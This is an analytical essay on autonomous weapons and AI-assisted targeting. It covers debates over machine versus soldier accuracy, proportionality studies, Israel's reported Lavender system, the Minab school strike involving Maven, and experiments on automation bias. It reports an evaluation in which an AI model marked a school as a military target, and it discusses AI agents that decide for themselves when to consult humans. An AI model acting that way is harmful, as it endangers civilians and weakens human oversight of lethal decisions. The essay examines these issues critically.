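Heller describes this ideal soldier as someone who sees the world accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger out of his decisions and reliably does what he decides to do. Real soldiers look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, stick too closely to the first number they hear and are too sure of their own judgment. Heller doubts that training can do much about this. He thinks it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers do, so he wants people to certify the weapons in advance instead of controlling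 them in use. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument about the freedom to hold fire would still apply even if he is right.

Trabucco and Heller are right that machines should be compared with real soldiers. By the same reasoning, the machines should be real too, and the comparison needs evidence about both.

### Anderson and Waxman against a ban

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, made one of the best-known cases against a ban in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They expect autonomy to arrive in small steps. A navy might begin with a missile defence that recommends a shot, then let it fire unless an officer objects, and later take the officer out of the decision because he is too slow to help. No single step seems an obvious place to stop. Heller quotes their conclusion that "incremental development and deployment of autonomous weapon systems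 is inevitable".

Anderson and Waxman also think a ban would be hard to enforce, since the difference between a legal drone and an illegal one might be a few lines of software. Governments that complied would give up the weapons while others cheated. And if the weapons could spare civilians, giving them up would be wrong as well as unwise. They would prefer the United States and its allies to set strict standards for testing and legal review, explain them in public and let them develop into shared rules.

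Some critics worry that governments will fight more wars if machines do the fighting. Anderson and Waxman reply that rejecting a safer weapon for this reason would treat soldiers and civilians as hostages, leaving them in danger to deter politicians from war. Heller, by contrast, calls the critics' worry the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons and thinks they understate it, because a weapon that kills fewer foreign civilians removes another reason not to go to war. But he points out that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect.

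The claim of inevitability is the weakest part of the case against a ban. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies used them widely, and most states have given up anti-personnel mines that their armies already owned. Anderson and Waxman's alternative also depends on governments keeping to standards they can loosen whenever they like.

### What soldiers in Iraq told the Army

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 survey. A US Army mental health team gave an anonymous questionnaire to 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, and for the first time included questions about ethics. 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Over 40 percent in each service would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. 55 percent of the soldiers and 40 percent of the marines said they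 would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

Fewer admitted to doing anything wrong themselves. About one in ten said they had damaged Iraqi property unnecessarily, and 4 percent of soldiers and 7 percent of marines said they had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating people as those with low levels. General David Petraeus, who commanded the forces in Iraq when the results came out, responded to them with an open letter to every service member there.

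The link with anger supports Arkin's account of why soldiers misbehave. The attitudes are harder to interpret, because a marine's answer about whether he would report a friend may not match what he would do. Even one who says he never would might report a friend he saw kill a child. The team also chose units that had seen a lot of fighting, so the percentages don't describe the whole force. But the men probably admitted to less than they did, because some will have concealed their actions even on an anonymous form.

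More fundamentally, the survey included no questions about targeting. Kicking a man during a house search is a different failure from mistaking a farmer for a bomber, and a drone that hunts radars would prevent neither. The results do support using machines for searches, patrols and other jobs in which angry soldiers meet civilians at close range, but those are also the jobs in which a machine would have the most trouble understanding what people are doing.

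### How many civilian deaths experts accept

The experiment in *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how people sitting calmly at a desk apply the proportionality rule, so anger cannot explain any poor decisions they made. An earlier Hebrew report, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), had already set out the scenarios and figures.

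The participants were 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each read about two possible air strikes in the same war. Country B has invaded country A without justification to annex territory, and after two weeks both sides have suffered heavy losses. In one strike, country A would bomb B's military headquarters, which would seriously weaken B's ability to run the war. In the other, it would bomb a fairly small air base, one of three, with only tactical value. Both targets are next to densely populated areas, and the chance to attack will probably be gone by tomorrow. Country A has no less harmful way to gain the same advantage.

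Participants who accepted that the target was legitimate could say that the strike was permissible only if no civilians died, almost regardless of how many civilians died, or up to a number of civilian deaths that they had to fill in. They could also say that they couldn't give a reasoned answer. The academics and officers mostly avoided the two extremes, as people who understand the rule should. The public divided fairly evenly between the two extremes and a number.

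The table gives the highest number of civilian deaths that people would accept, counting only those who named a number. The range in brackets covers the middle half of their answers.

| | Headquarters | Air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| Public | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

Even within the middle half of the academics' answers, one academic might accept ten times as many deaths at the headquarters as another. The full set of answers varied far more. The officers' mean for the air base was 30,888, and a single answer of three million among 99 officers would by itself produce a mean of about that size.

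Statman and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the width of the middle half of the answers by the median, and treated anything above 1 as unreliable. For all the academics judging the headquarters, the result was 450 divided by 125, or 3.6. When they separated Americans from the others, the best score was 1.15, for non-American academics judging the headquarters, and the worst was 5.43, for American officers judging the same target. Combat experience made no real difference among the officers, nor did field of study among the academics.

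The experts were more sensitive to relevant facts than the public. On average, individual academics and officers accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule requires for a more valuable target. The public showed no reliable difference. Still, the officers' median was 50 deaths for both targets, so many of them may have made little or no distinction.

The researchers also tested for bias. They varied which target came first, described some strikes as future and others as past, and told some participants that 30 civilians would die or had died. None of these details should change how many deaths are acceptable. The researchers report that at least one of them influenced the academics and the public, but that they found no such effect among the officers. This is weak evidence that academics are easily swayed or that officers are immune, because none of the effects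 in the appendix passes the usual 5 percent test of statistical significance.

Small samples are another reason for caution, since the medians in the table come from only 66 to 69 academics and 99 officers. The scenarios also leave out much that a commander would know, such as how quickly the enemy could replace the headquarters. Mordechai Kremnitzer, an Israeli legal scholar who commented on the results, thinks people disagreed partly because they made different guesses about the military advantage. If so, a proper briefing would bring some of their answers closer together.

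People can also disagree about the limit and still agree about a particular attack. At least three quarters of the officers who named a number would have accepted 30 deaths to destroy the headquarters, but only about a quarter would have accepted more than 200. They would have disagreed about an attack that would kill 100 people. The law allows some of this disagreement because the Galić test is based only on what a reasonable person could have expected, but that offers little reassurance to the people living next to the headquarters.

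The Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than the Americans. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes this as the most interesting finding. But answers given in peacetime may poorly predict how officers act after a shock. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked, the Israeli military authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, including strikes on low-ranking fighters.

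Some of the variation may come from how people respond to large numbers. Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Problem with Proportionality in War* summarises work by the psychologist Paul Slovic and a co-author, who found that people see a life as less important to protect when it is one of many at risk. They also think leaders tend to put security first because this is easier to defend, and they recommend structured decision analysis to counter both tendencies. Software would have an advantage with large numbers because it could give each death the same weight regardless of the total.

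### Judging an attack after the fact

One night in September 2009, Taliban fighters stole two fuel trucks from NATO and got them stuck on a riverbank near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan. Villagers came to siphon the fuel. A German officer called in an American jet, which bombed the trucks and killed up to 142 people, most of them civilians. German prosecutors cleared the officers involved because they had not known civilians were there.

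The rule against hindsight required the prosecutors to ignore the number of dead. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested whether people can do this. They wrote three hypothetical cases, one based on Kunduz, and gave all participants the same facts about the decision, but told some that no civilians had died and others that civilians had.

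Furze (2019), in *How do you judge tough military decisions?*, reports on an experiment in which people judged whether an attack was lawful. Under the law, whether civilians died should have made no difference, but people tended to call the attack unlawful if civilians had died and lawful if they hadn't. This bias appeared in all four groups: Australian officers, law students in Melbourne, and Israeli students with and without combat experience. The Australian officers resisted it better than most, and the Israelis with combat experience resisted it best. Broude and Levy conclude, cautiously, that people who have made operational decisions may be less prone to the bias than legal experts.

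Part of the veterans' advantage might instead come from sympathy with the commander. Somebody who has been in combat may approve the attack whatever happened, which would look the same as ignoring the outcome.

The experiment has limited relevance to Heller's claim about soldiers because it measures a bias in investigators. A commander deciding whether to attack does not yet know the outcome, but he may know that people will judge him by it. Inbar Levy mentions research in which people who expected such judgment took fewer risks. That caution could protect civilians if it made commanders check the riverbank more carefully, or endanger them if it made commanders delay attacks that would have protected a village.

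If a machine replaced the commander, people would still investigate its attacks. The machine could keep an exact record of its sensor data and calculations, which would help investigators reconstruct what was known at the time. But they would still know the results, for example from photographs of the dead, and they might blame a careful designer for bad luck or clear a careless one because nobody happened to be standing near the target.

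### How far human restraint can improve

Heller doubts that training can fix biased reasoning, but conduct may be easier to change. After the 2006 survey, the Army tried a battlefield ethics course with an infantry brigade in Iraq. Officers and sergeants showed their own soldiers film clips and led discussions about them. Christopher Warner and colleagues reported the results in *The Lancet* in 2011, comparing anonymous surveys of 397 soldiers before the course and 421 three months after it. The share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5 percent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 percent.

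There was no comparison group, so quieter months or new orders might explain some of the change. The soldiers might also have just learned which answers the Army wanted. Even so, the kind of survey Arkin uses to show how badly soldiers behave also suggests that they can behave noticeably better after a short course.

Orders may matter even more than courses. On 2 July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of NATO forces in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive ordering leaders at all levels to "scrutinize and limit" air support and similar force against homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. Troops could bomb or shell a residential compound only under narrow conditions, which NATO kept secret. They could still defend themselves if they had no other option. Afghan forces were to lead any entry into a house, and nobody was to fire into a mosque except in self-defence.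 A directive in January 2010 restricted night raids.

The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted civilian deaths, and the website iCasualties counted deaths among foreign troops.

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed by foreign and Afghan government forces | 828 | 596 | 440 |
| Of these, in air strikes | 552 | 359 | 171 |
| Civilians killed by insurgents | 1,160 | 1,630 | 2,080 |
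| Foreign troops killed | 295 | 521 | 711 |

Deaths caused by the government's side fell by almost half in two years, and deaths from air strikes fell by more than two thirds. The directive wasn't the only cause, since earlier commanders had issued weaker versions and NATO may have needed aircraft less with more soldiers on the ground. But the fighting was getting heavier throughout, which makes the fall hard to explain without the orders. The directive also had limits, as German officers called in the strike on the fuel trucks two months after McChrystal signed it.

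Many soldiers believed the restrictions were getting them killed. In September 2009 insurgents ambushed Afghan troops and their American trainers near the village of Ganjgal. Officers at a nearby headquarters refused repeated requests for artillery fire, and five Americans died. Military investigators blamed negligent leadership at the headquarters, while critics of the directive blamed its restrictions. When Petraeus replaced McChrystal in 2010, he kept most of the limits but forbade subordinate commanders to tighten them without his approval.

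The rise in troop deaths is weaker support for the critics than it looks, because the number of foreign troops roughly doubled in the same period and many moved into Taliban-held areas. Homemade bombs caused a large share of the deaths, and an air strike on a house would not have prevented most of those. Larry Lewis, who analysed incident reports for the US military, found no sign that the effort to protect civilians had increased troop casualties. Luke Condra and colleagues (2010) estimated in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* that avoiding an average incident, in which NATO forces killed two civilians, would have meant about six fewer attacks in that district over the next six weeks. Neither finding rules out that troops died because of the directive in particular firefights, such as Ganjgal.

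Governments can reverse such gains. In 2017 the Pentagon loosened its rules for air strikes in Afghanistan. Civilian deaths from the strikes rose by about 330 percent between 2016 and 2019, according to Neta Crawford, a political scientist who studied the figures for Brown University's Costs of War project.

These results weaken Arkin's comparison, because a machine has to be better than soldiers under good orders, not just soldiers under bad ones. They also weaken the idea that keeping a person in charge protects civilians by itself, since the soldiers of 2010 were presumably no kinder than those of 2008. A government could also make machines more permissive by changing their settings, without having to persuade anyone to go along.

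### Schwarz and Renic's reply to Heller

Heller asks critics to stop idealising soldiers. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, accept that people in war are cognitively and morally flawed, and say that no serious critic thinks otherwise. But they accuse Heller of idealising machines, because he compares flawed people with a machine that sees accurately and reasons well, when no such machine exists.

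Their best evidence is that some of Heller's figures come from marketing. He cites an accuracy of 94.78 percent from Malong Technologies' marketing material to show that software can recognise objects as well as people can. He cites "nearly 95% certainty" from a promotional video for a scanner that finds concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels to show that software will tell real guns from fake ones. Companies choose favourable conditions for such tests, and people in shopping malls don't use camouflage or smoke to fool the scanner.

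Even a genuine accuracy rate of 95 percent might be far too low. Suppose 1,000 people cross a market square and ten of them are carrying guns. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time about both armed and unarmed people would correctly flag nine or ten of those carrying guns, but it would also flag about 50 people without guns. Roughly five out of six alarms would be false. Soldiers watching the square would also make mistakes. Finding out whether they or the detector make more would require testing both on the same footage, with the same time to decide.

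Schwarz and Renic add that developers often train military software on limited or unsuitable data, and that its performance can collapse when conditions change slightly. They report that software has particular trouble recognising violent behaviour, because violent acts differ greatly from one another and often resemble harmless ones. They call the belief that machines will one day outperform people morally "an article of faith". Some of their evidence on computer vision dates from 2020 and may be out of date. They expect better data and hardware to reduce some of the problems. They also reject Heller's comparison with the CAPTOR mine because, they say, the weapons that worry critics use AI to choose among a much wider range of targets.

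They also have an objection that no test result could refute. In their view, people wrote the law of war for people, with human abilities and limits in mind, and judging a soldier like a piece of equipment leaves out what killing means to the person who does it. Heller replied in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that they are inconsistent, because they say in one place that comparing people and machines is not productive, and in another they make the comparison and conclude that people do better.

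He has a point about the wording, but the two positions are compatible. Someone can think both that accuracy is the wrong test and that machines would fail it. Together, though, these positions give a government little guidance on what to do if machines start to pass. Schwarz and Renic have shown that Heller is more confident than his evidence warrants, but not that he will turn out to be wrong. As the detector in the market square improves, their case will depend increasingly on the objection that accuracy is the wrong test.

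### A standard to build to

The disagreement that Statman and colleagues found gives supporters of delegation a good argument. If one officer would accept 30 deaths and another would accept 200 in the same case, a family's safety depends on which of them is on duty. Software would treat the same case the same way every time.

But people would still have to decide how much harm a machine may cause. Arkin's governor blocks a shot when the expected harm exceeds the permitted level, and it can't determine that level itself. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute that he and his co-authors had hoped experts could supply the figure that converts military value into an acceptable number of civilian deaths, but the experts couldn't. Training software on past human decisions would not avoid the problem. A system trained on the decisions of the American officers in the study would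 permit more deaths than one trained on those of the Israelis, and a system trained on both might produce a compromise that neither group accepts.

One answer is to attack only when nearly everyone would agree. Statman and colleagues think experts can reliably recognise extreme cases, and that the drafters of the treaty may have had only those in mind when they wrote "excessive". An army could therefore set a very low limit and have the weapon refer anything above it to a person. This would work only if software can estimate the harm and the advantage well enough to apply the limit. Caution can also be dangerous, because not attacking may leave the attacker's own civilians at risk. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggest holding fire in doubtful cases unless the country's survival is at stake, but somebody would have to judge whether it is before the software could apply that rule.

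Amichai Cohen, an Israeli law professor who also commented on the study, thinks the search for a number is a mistake. He says that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of a disproportionate attack, the accused had also failed to take precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone. In his view, the rule mainly requires a careful process. Commanders must gather information, plan to reduce harm, give warnings, leave the decision to whoever knows most, and investigate afterwards. Engineers could build some of this into a weapon, for instance by preventing it from firing until it has checked recent images of the area. It would be harder to build in the duty to gather whatever information a reasonable commander would, since that depends on the case.

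A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, is even less useful to an engineer. It argues that the experts' disagreement casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance, and suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that asks how a person of good character would act. This approach might help a military academy decide whom to promote, but it would not tell a programmer what code to write.

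Governments sometimes choose a number anyway. According to JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025), some military manuals give maximum ratios. If an army programmed a thousand drones with a ratio that was too high, they would all repeat the error until somebody corrected it, whereas a lenient officer affects only the strikes he approves. If the government published the ratio, however, a court or a parliament could examine it before the war started, which it can't do with an officer's intuition.

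## Whether the human choice stays real when software proposes the target

Armies that use software for targeting have mostly kept a person between the program and the weapon. In March 2026 DefenseScoop quoted Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command as promising that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot". But an officer who makes the final decision can have very little to base it on if software has chosen what he sees and he has only seconds to look at it.

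### What the software changes

In the planned strike on the bomb workshop, analysts sifted the evidence themselves. A decision support system can do much of that work before anyone sees the evidence. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) distinguishes between software that collects and displays data, software that predicts what is likely, and software that recommends a course of action. An officer given a map of every truck in a district still has to decide which trucks matter, but software that produces a ranked list of trucks to attack has already made that selection.

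The officer's task also changes from judging what a man is doing to deciding whether there is any reason to reject an entry on a list. He may not see that reason, because the list doesn't show evidence that the software never received or weighted lightly. For example, a program that infers from phone contacts that a man belongs to an armed group may have no record that he repairs phones for a living.

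Software also produces many more targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that his analysts used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 in a day. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that 20 people in an American corps used the Maven Smart System to do the targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003.

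More targets can mean more mistakes even if the software is more accurate than the analysts. Suppose analysts propose 20 targets a day and get 15 percent wrong, which is three errors. If software proposes 300 and gets only 5 percent wrong, it makes 15. Armies may also leave fewer lawful targets alone, because they used to spare many enemy fighters simply by not knowing where to find them.

### How long each target gets

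Suppose software proposes 300 targets a day to ten reviewers, who each spend eight hours reviewing. Together they have 4,800 minutes, or 16 minutes per target. If two people have to check each target separately, each has eight minutes.

| Targets proposed per day | One reviewer per target | Two reviewers per target |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96 minutes | 48 minutes each |
| 300 | 16 minutes | 8 minutes each |
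| 1,000 | 4.8 minutes | 2.4 minutes each |

A careful reviewer might want to see a recent satellite image, the original intercepts and the no-strike list. If checking these takes 45 minutes per target, the team can review 106 targets a day and would need 29 people to review all 300.

The team could instead give every target five minutes and use the remaining 3,300 minutes for full checks on the 73 that look most doubtful. This works only if five minutes is enough to spot the doubtful ones. Sorting the targets by the software's confidence score would not help catch an old record that everyone has wrongly trusted for years.

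### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting systems during the war. Four of them said the system at one stage listed as many as 37,000 men. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender reportedly gave people a score from 1 to 100, and the army accepted the system after a check put its accuracy at about 90 percent.

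The officers said that early in the war they did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone. Longreads (2024) reprinted one source's account of spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man. An officer quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

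At 20 seconds per name, ten officers could review all 37,000 names in under three working days. If the 90 percent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those names would be wrong. Officers who checked only that a target was male would catch the women listed by mistake, but not the male civilians. Nobody has shown that officers reviewed the whole list this way or that the army attacked everyone on it.

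The army denied the central claim, saying in a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The army also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it assesses expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

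Some of this is compatible with what the officers said, since the statement describes what the directives require and the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that in both accounts software examines the data first, but that they differ on how much analysis people did afterwards. The denial that AI identifies suspects is harder to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture. In it, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described software that had found new suspected Hamas commanders by comparing people with known commanders. He also said that people made the decisions.

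*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems. No independent investigator has confirmed the error rate, how long the practice of 20-second reviews lasted, or whether anyone else checked the targets more carefully before a strike. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. One of the tools used mobile-phone data to estimate how many people had left an area, which affects judgments of proportionality as well as the choice of target.

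The Associated Press reported a case in February 2025 that shows what a proper check can achieve. An Israeli intelligence officer found several people's files in which the only incriminating item was a spreadsheet titled "finals". He opened it and found a list of at least 1,000 students taking exams. A reviewer who saw only a score would have had no reason to object. The only source for the story is one anonymous officer, and it does not show how many similar mistakes other reviewers missed.

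### The school in Minab

The war with Iran produced the most detailed account so far of how software and human review can fail together. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the opening day, 28 February 2026, and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity. The first day's average of one target every 86 seconds doesn't measure review time, because many people worked in parallel and planners had presumably prepared much of the list in advance.

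The elementary school in Minab was among the places hit that day. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays a September Bloomberg report, based on unnamed officials, about an internal Pentagon review of the strike. The officials said Central Command's staff had used Maven to do in minutes much of the target preparation that once took hours. The site was on record as a military compound, although satellite images had shown changes there for almost a decade. Some of the staff relied on Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

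Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not linked to the main targeting database. Nobody from the civilian harm teams, which Hegseth had cut, reviewed the site before the attack. The officials named those cuts as one of the causes, along with the old intelligence and the reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

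The Pentagon has not published the review. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the reporting does not show that software decided by itself to attack a school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. It also relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Petraeus is probably right, but the public still doesn't know who approved the target, how long that person looked at it or what was on the screen.

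People have made nearly the same mistake without AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence officers had confused it with a Yugoslav military supply office. The databases meant for catching such errors listed the embassy's old address, and an analyst's doubts about the target did not stop the strike. So Maven may not have caused the error at Minab. The stronger charge is that staff stopped looking for such errors because they thought the software was checking for them.

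A later experiment suggests that current AI models would have been poor at finding mistakes in a target list. The testing company Vals gave several models satellite photographs of the area from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separates the school from the compound, and asked them to mark military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials, the highest rate of any model tested, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said such use was against its rules. The test was much simpler than real targeting, and it asked the models to find targets rather than mistakes in a list. It also did not show that any of these models played a part in the strike.

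### What experiments show about automation bias

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published the largest experiment on this question in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's. Participants gave an answer and then, in most versions, saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how well trained the adviser was said to be and recorded whether people changed their answers.

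As Shany and Shereshevsky summarise the results, people trusted a highly trained human more than a highly trained AI, but a poorly trained AI more than a poorly trained human, so they were not simply deferring to machines. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too readily, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The middle group may be the worrying one for an army, since a short course on a new system could produce that kind of user.

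Colin Holbrook and colleagues found much stronger deference in 2024. Their participants, students and people recruited online, saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then classified one image from memory and decided whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave a randomly generated opinion. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50. The task may partly explain the difference from Horowitz and Kahn's results, because people who are unsure what they saw a second ago have little basis for rejecting confident advice.

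Studies suggest that people closer to the real decisions are cautious about AI. Shany and Shereshevsky cite an experiment by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which national security experts were less likely to start military action when AI rather than human analysts had interpreted the intelligence. In another, Christopher Whyte found that decision-makers in a simulated cyber conflict relied on AI more readily when it assisted human analysts than when it was the only basis for acting. An officer using Maven is in the first of these situations, where AI assists human analysts. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at American war colleges and found that they do not automatically trust AI weapons, but an officer who says he distrusts software may still approve what it proposes when he is tired.

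None of these experiments can show how people behave in combat. Participants judge a handful of images rather than a full shift's worth, their mistakes kill nobody, and no commander is pressing them for more targets. Real operators also get months of training and learn where their system tends to fail. High stakes might make them more careful than the participants, or exhaustion might make them less careful. Changing an answer after advice is reasonable if the adviser is usually right, so the useful measure is how often people follow wrong advice.

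In one well-documented wartime case, an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet in March 2003, killing both crew, after its software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn et al., 2024) compares Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, and describes a Navy approach that kept operators more closely involved. Deference to the software therefore seems to depend partly on training and not only on human nature. But the crew of the USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, misread data that the system had right, so teaching them to trust their own impressions would not have helped.

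### Whether a constrained choice is enough

Shany and Shereshevsky call the extent of automation bias an open empirical question. They think their objection to autonomous weapons does not apply to accurate software that proposes targets, even if soldiers defer heavily to it. An officer who accepts the software's view that a target is lawful can still decide not to attack, for reasons unrelated to the law or the quality of the intelligence.

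By one standard, a human choice is real if the person has the "formal ability to choose", however strong the pressure to choose one way. Soldiers have always acted under pressure from comrades and superiors, and courts still hold them responsible.

Shany and Shereshevsky are right that accepting advice about what is lawful differs from giving up the freedom to show restraint, but a purely formal ability to refuse is a very low standard. Orwell held fire because he could see a man holding up his trousers. An officer looking at a name, a score and the roof of a house sees nothing that might make him hesitate. If a formal ability to refuse is enough, an autonomous drone with an abort button that nobody has time to press would also seem to meet the standard, which is hard to reconcile with their case against autonomous weapons.

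Bode thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether a person is present at the end. In her account, people and software share the capacity to decide, and the balance between them depends on how they work together. It shifts towards the software when there is too much data, too little time, or several linked systems, where one program's output becomes the next one's input. The person who approves the result may then be "ornamental". She also uses Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a process they hardly controlled. This possibility is a problem for Shany and Shereshevsky, who treat legal responsibility as a sign that soldiers have enough agency.

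Bode suggests that armies may have less to fear from software that processes data than from software that nominates targets. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, sees the danger earlier, in the processing itself. She is concerned with agents built on large language models, which plan their own steps, use other tools, check the results and try again. A commander might tell such an agent that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and ask it to find out which. The agent would decide which cameras to use, whether a patch of blue matches the hostage's clothes, and when to ask a human.

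Older software stops for human input at points that people fixed beforehand. Davidovic argues that a software agent instead determines when to ask for input, and also interprets its own instructions. It breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones and reorders them as the situation changes. It may also accept weaker evidence because it has stored data from an earlier case in which tree shade altered the colour of a similar vehicle. Two situations that look identical to an officer could therefore lead to different recommendations, and he would have trouble telling whether the agent had used information he lacked or had made a mistake.

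Davidovic's test for human judgment is whether it helps explain what happened. She imagines a police officer who tells a prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent man, but what the police officer withheld explains the charge. In the same way, Davidovic says, an officer who approves a target based on evidence that an AI agent selected has not exercised judgment in any substantial sense. Real-time human supervision of the agent would not solve this, because the supervisors would need another AI system to keep up with it.

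One difficulty for Davidovic's argument is that commanders already depend on evidence selected by others, as in the bomb workshop case. She could answer that a person exercised judgment there, and that an investigator can ask the analyst why he left something out. An AI agent can also give a reason, but nobody can yet be confident that it is the real one. Her argument is also partly a forecast. She says it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents, although the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for them in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

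The prosecutor example applies best to mistakes. If the prosecutor had believed the evidence and decided not to charge the man because he was dying, her own choice would explain the outcome, whatever the police had left out. Davidovic can therefore be right that agents take over the judgment of facts while Shany and Shereshevsky are right that the officer keeps the freedom to hold fire. But an army that relies on the officer's approval to prevent mistakes needs him to judge the facts, and he usually has to know something about the target before he will choose to hold fire.

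### What would count as a real choice

The officer's choice is more than a formality only if he has enough time to make a check that could change his decision. The time required depends on the check. A few seconds may be enough to confirm that a missile is heading for the ship, but he may need more than an hour to establish why a man's phone keeps contacting a militant's.

The reviewer also needs information from outside the recommendation. The Israeli officer who opened the spreadsheet had it, and so would anyone who looked at a current photograph of the Minab school. Adding a second reviewer provides little more protection if both look at the same score.

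The reviewer has to be able to decline lawful targets as well as doubtful ones, and should not have to prove the software wrong to do so. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation to a superior, a tired reviewer will tend to approve. The law permits him not to attack, but like a soldier under orders, he can use that permission only if his commander also gives it to him.

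Finally, an army must not penalize a reviewer for declining a target. Abraham's sources said their superiors shouted at them to produce more targets. Promoting analysts by how many targets they approve has the same effect less openly. Commanders could still discipline a reviewer who refuses everything out of laziness, but they would have to look at his reasons and not just at how many targets he refused.

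An army could partly measure whether reviewers are making a real choice. Airport security services insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice, and commanders could similarly add false targets to the review queue while blocking any attack on them. Suppose reviewers reject only 10 of 50 false targets. If the software is wrong about 15 of its 300 proposals a day and those errors are equally hard to spot, about 12 will get through. A low rejection rate on real proposals would tell commanders much less, since it could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking. The test can't measure restraint, because there is no correct number of lawful targets for an officer to spare.

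After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. According to Zee News, a person familiar with the matter said the functions had already found some anomalies. They may well prevent another such strike, but they also give reviewers a better reason to assume that the software will catch an outdated record, an assumption Central Command staff reportedly made in February.

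## Whether software can exercise discretion

The functions that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike do a small part of a reviewer's job. If software could do the whole job, an army might not need the reviewer.

To exercise discretion, a program would have to apply open standards, such as the ban on "excessive" harm, to situations nobody had described to it in advance. It would also have to decline some lawful attacks for good reasons. Even if it did both, people could deny that it exercised discretion, which requires considering the particular case before choosing. The program might only respond to the case without considering it, as a thermostat responds to the temperature of a particular room.

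### Language models in a simulated war

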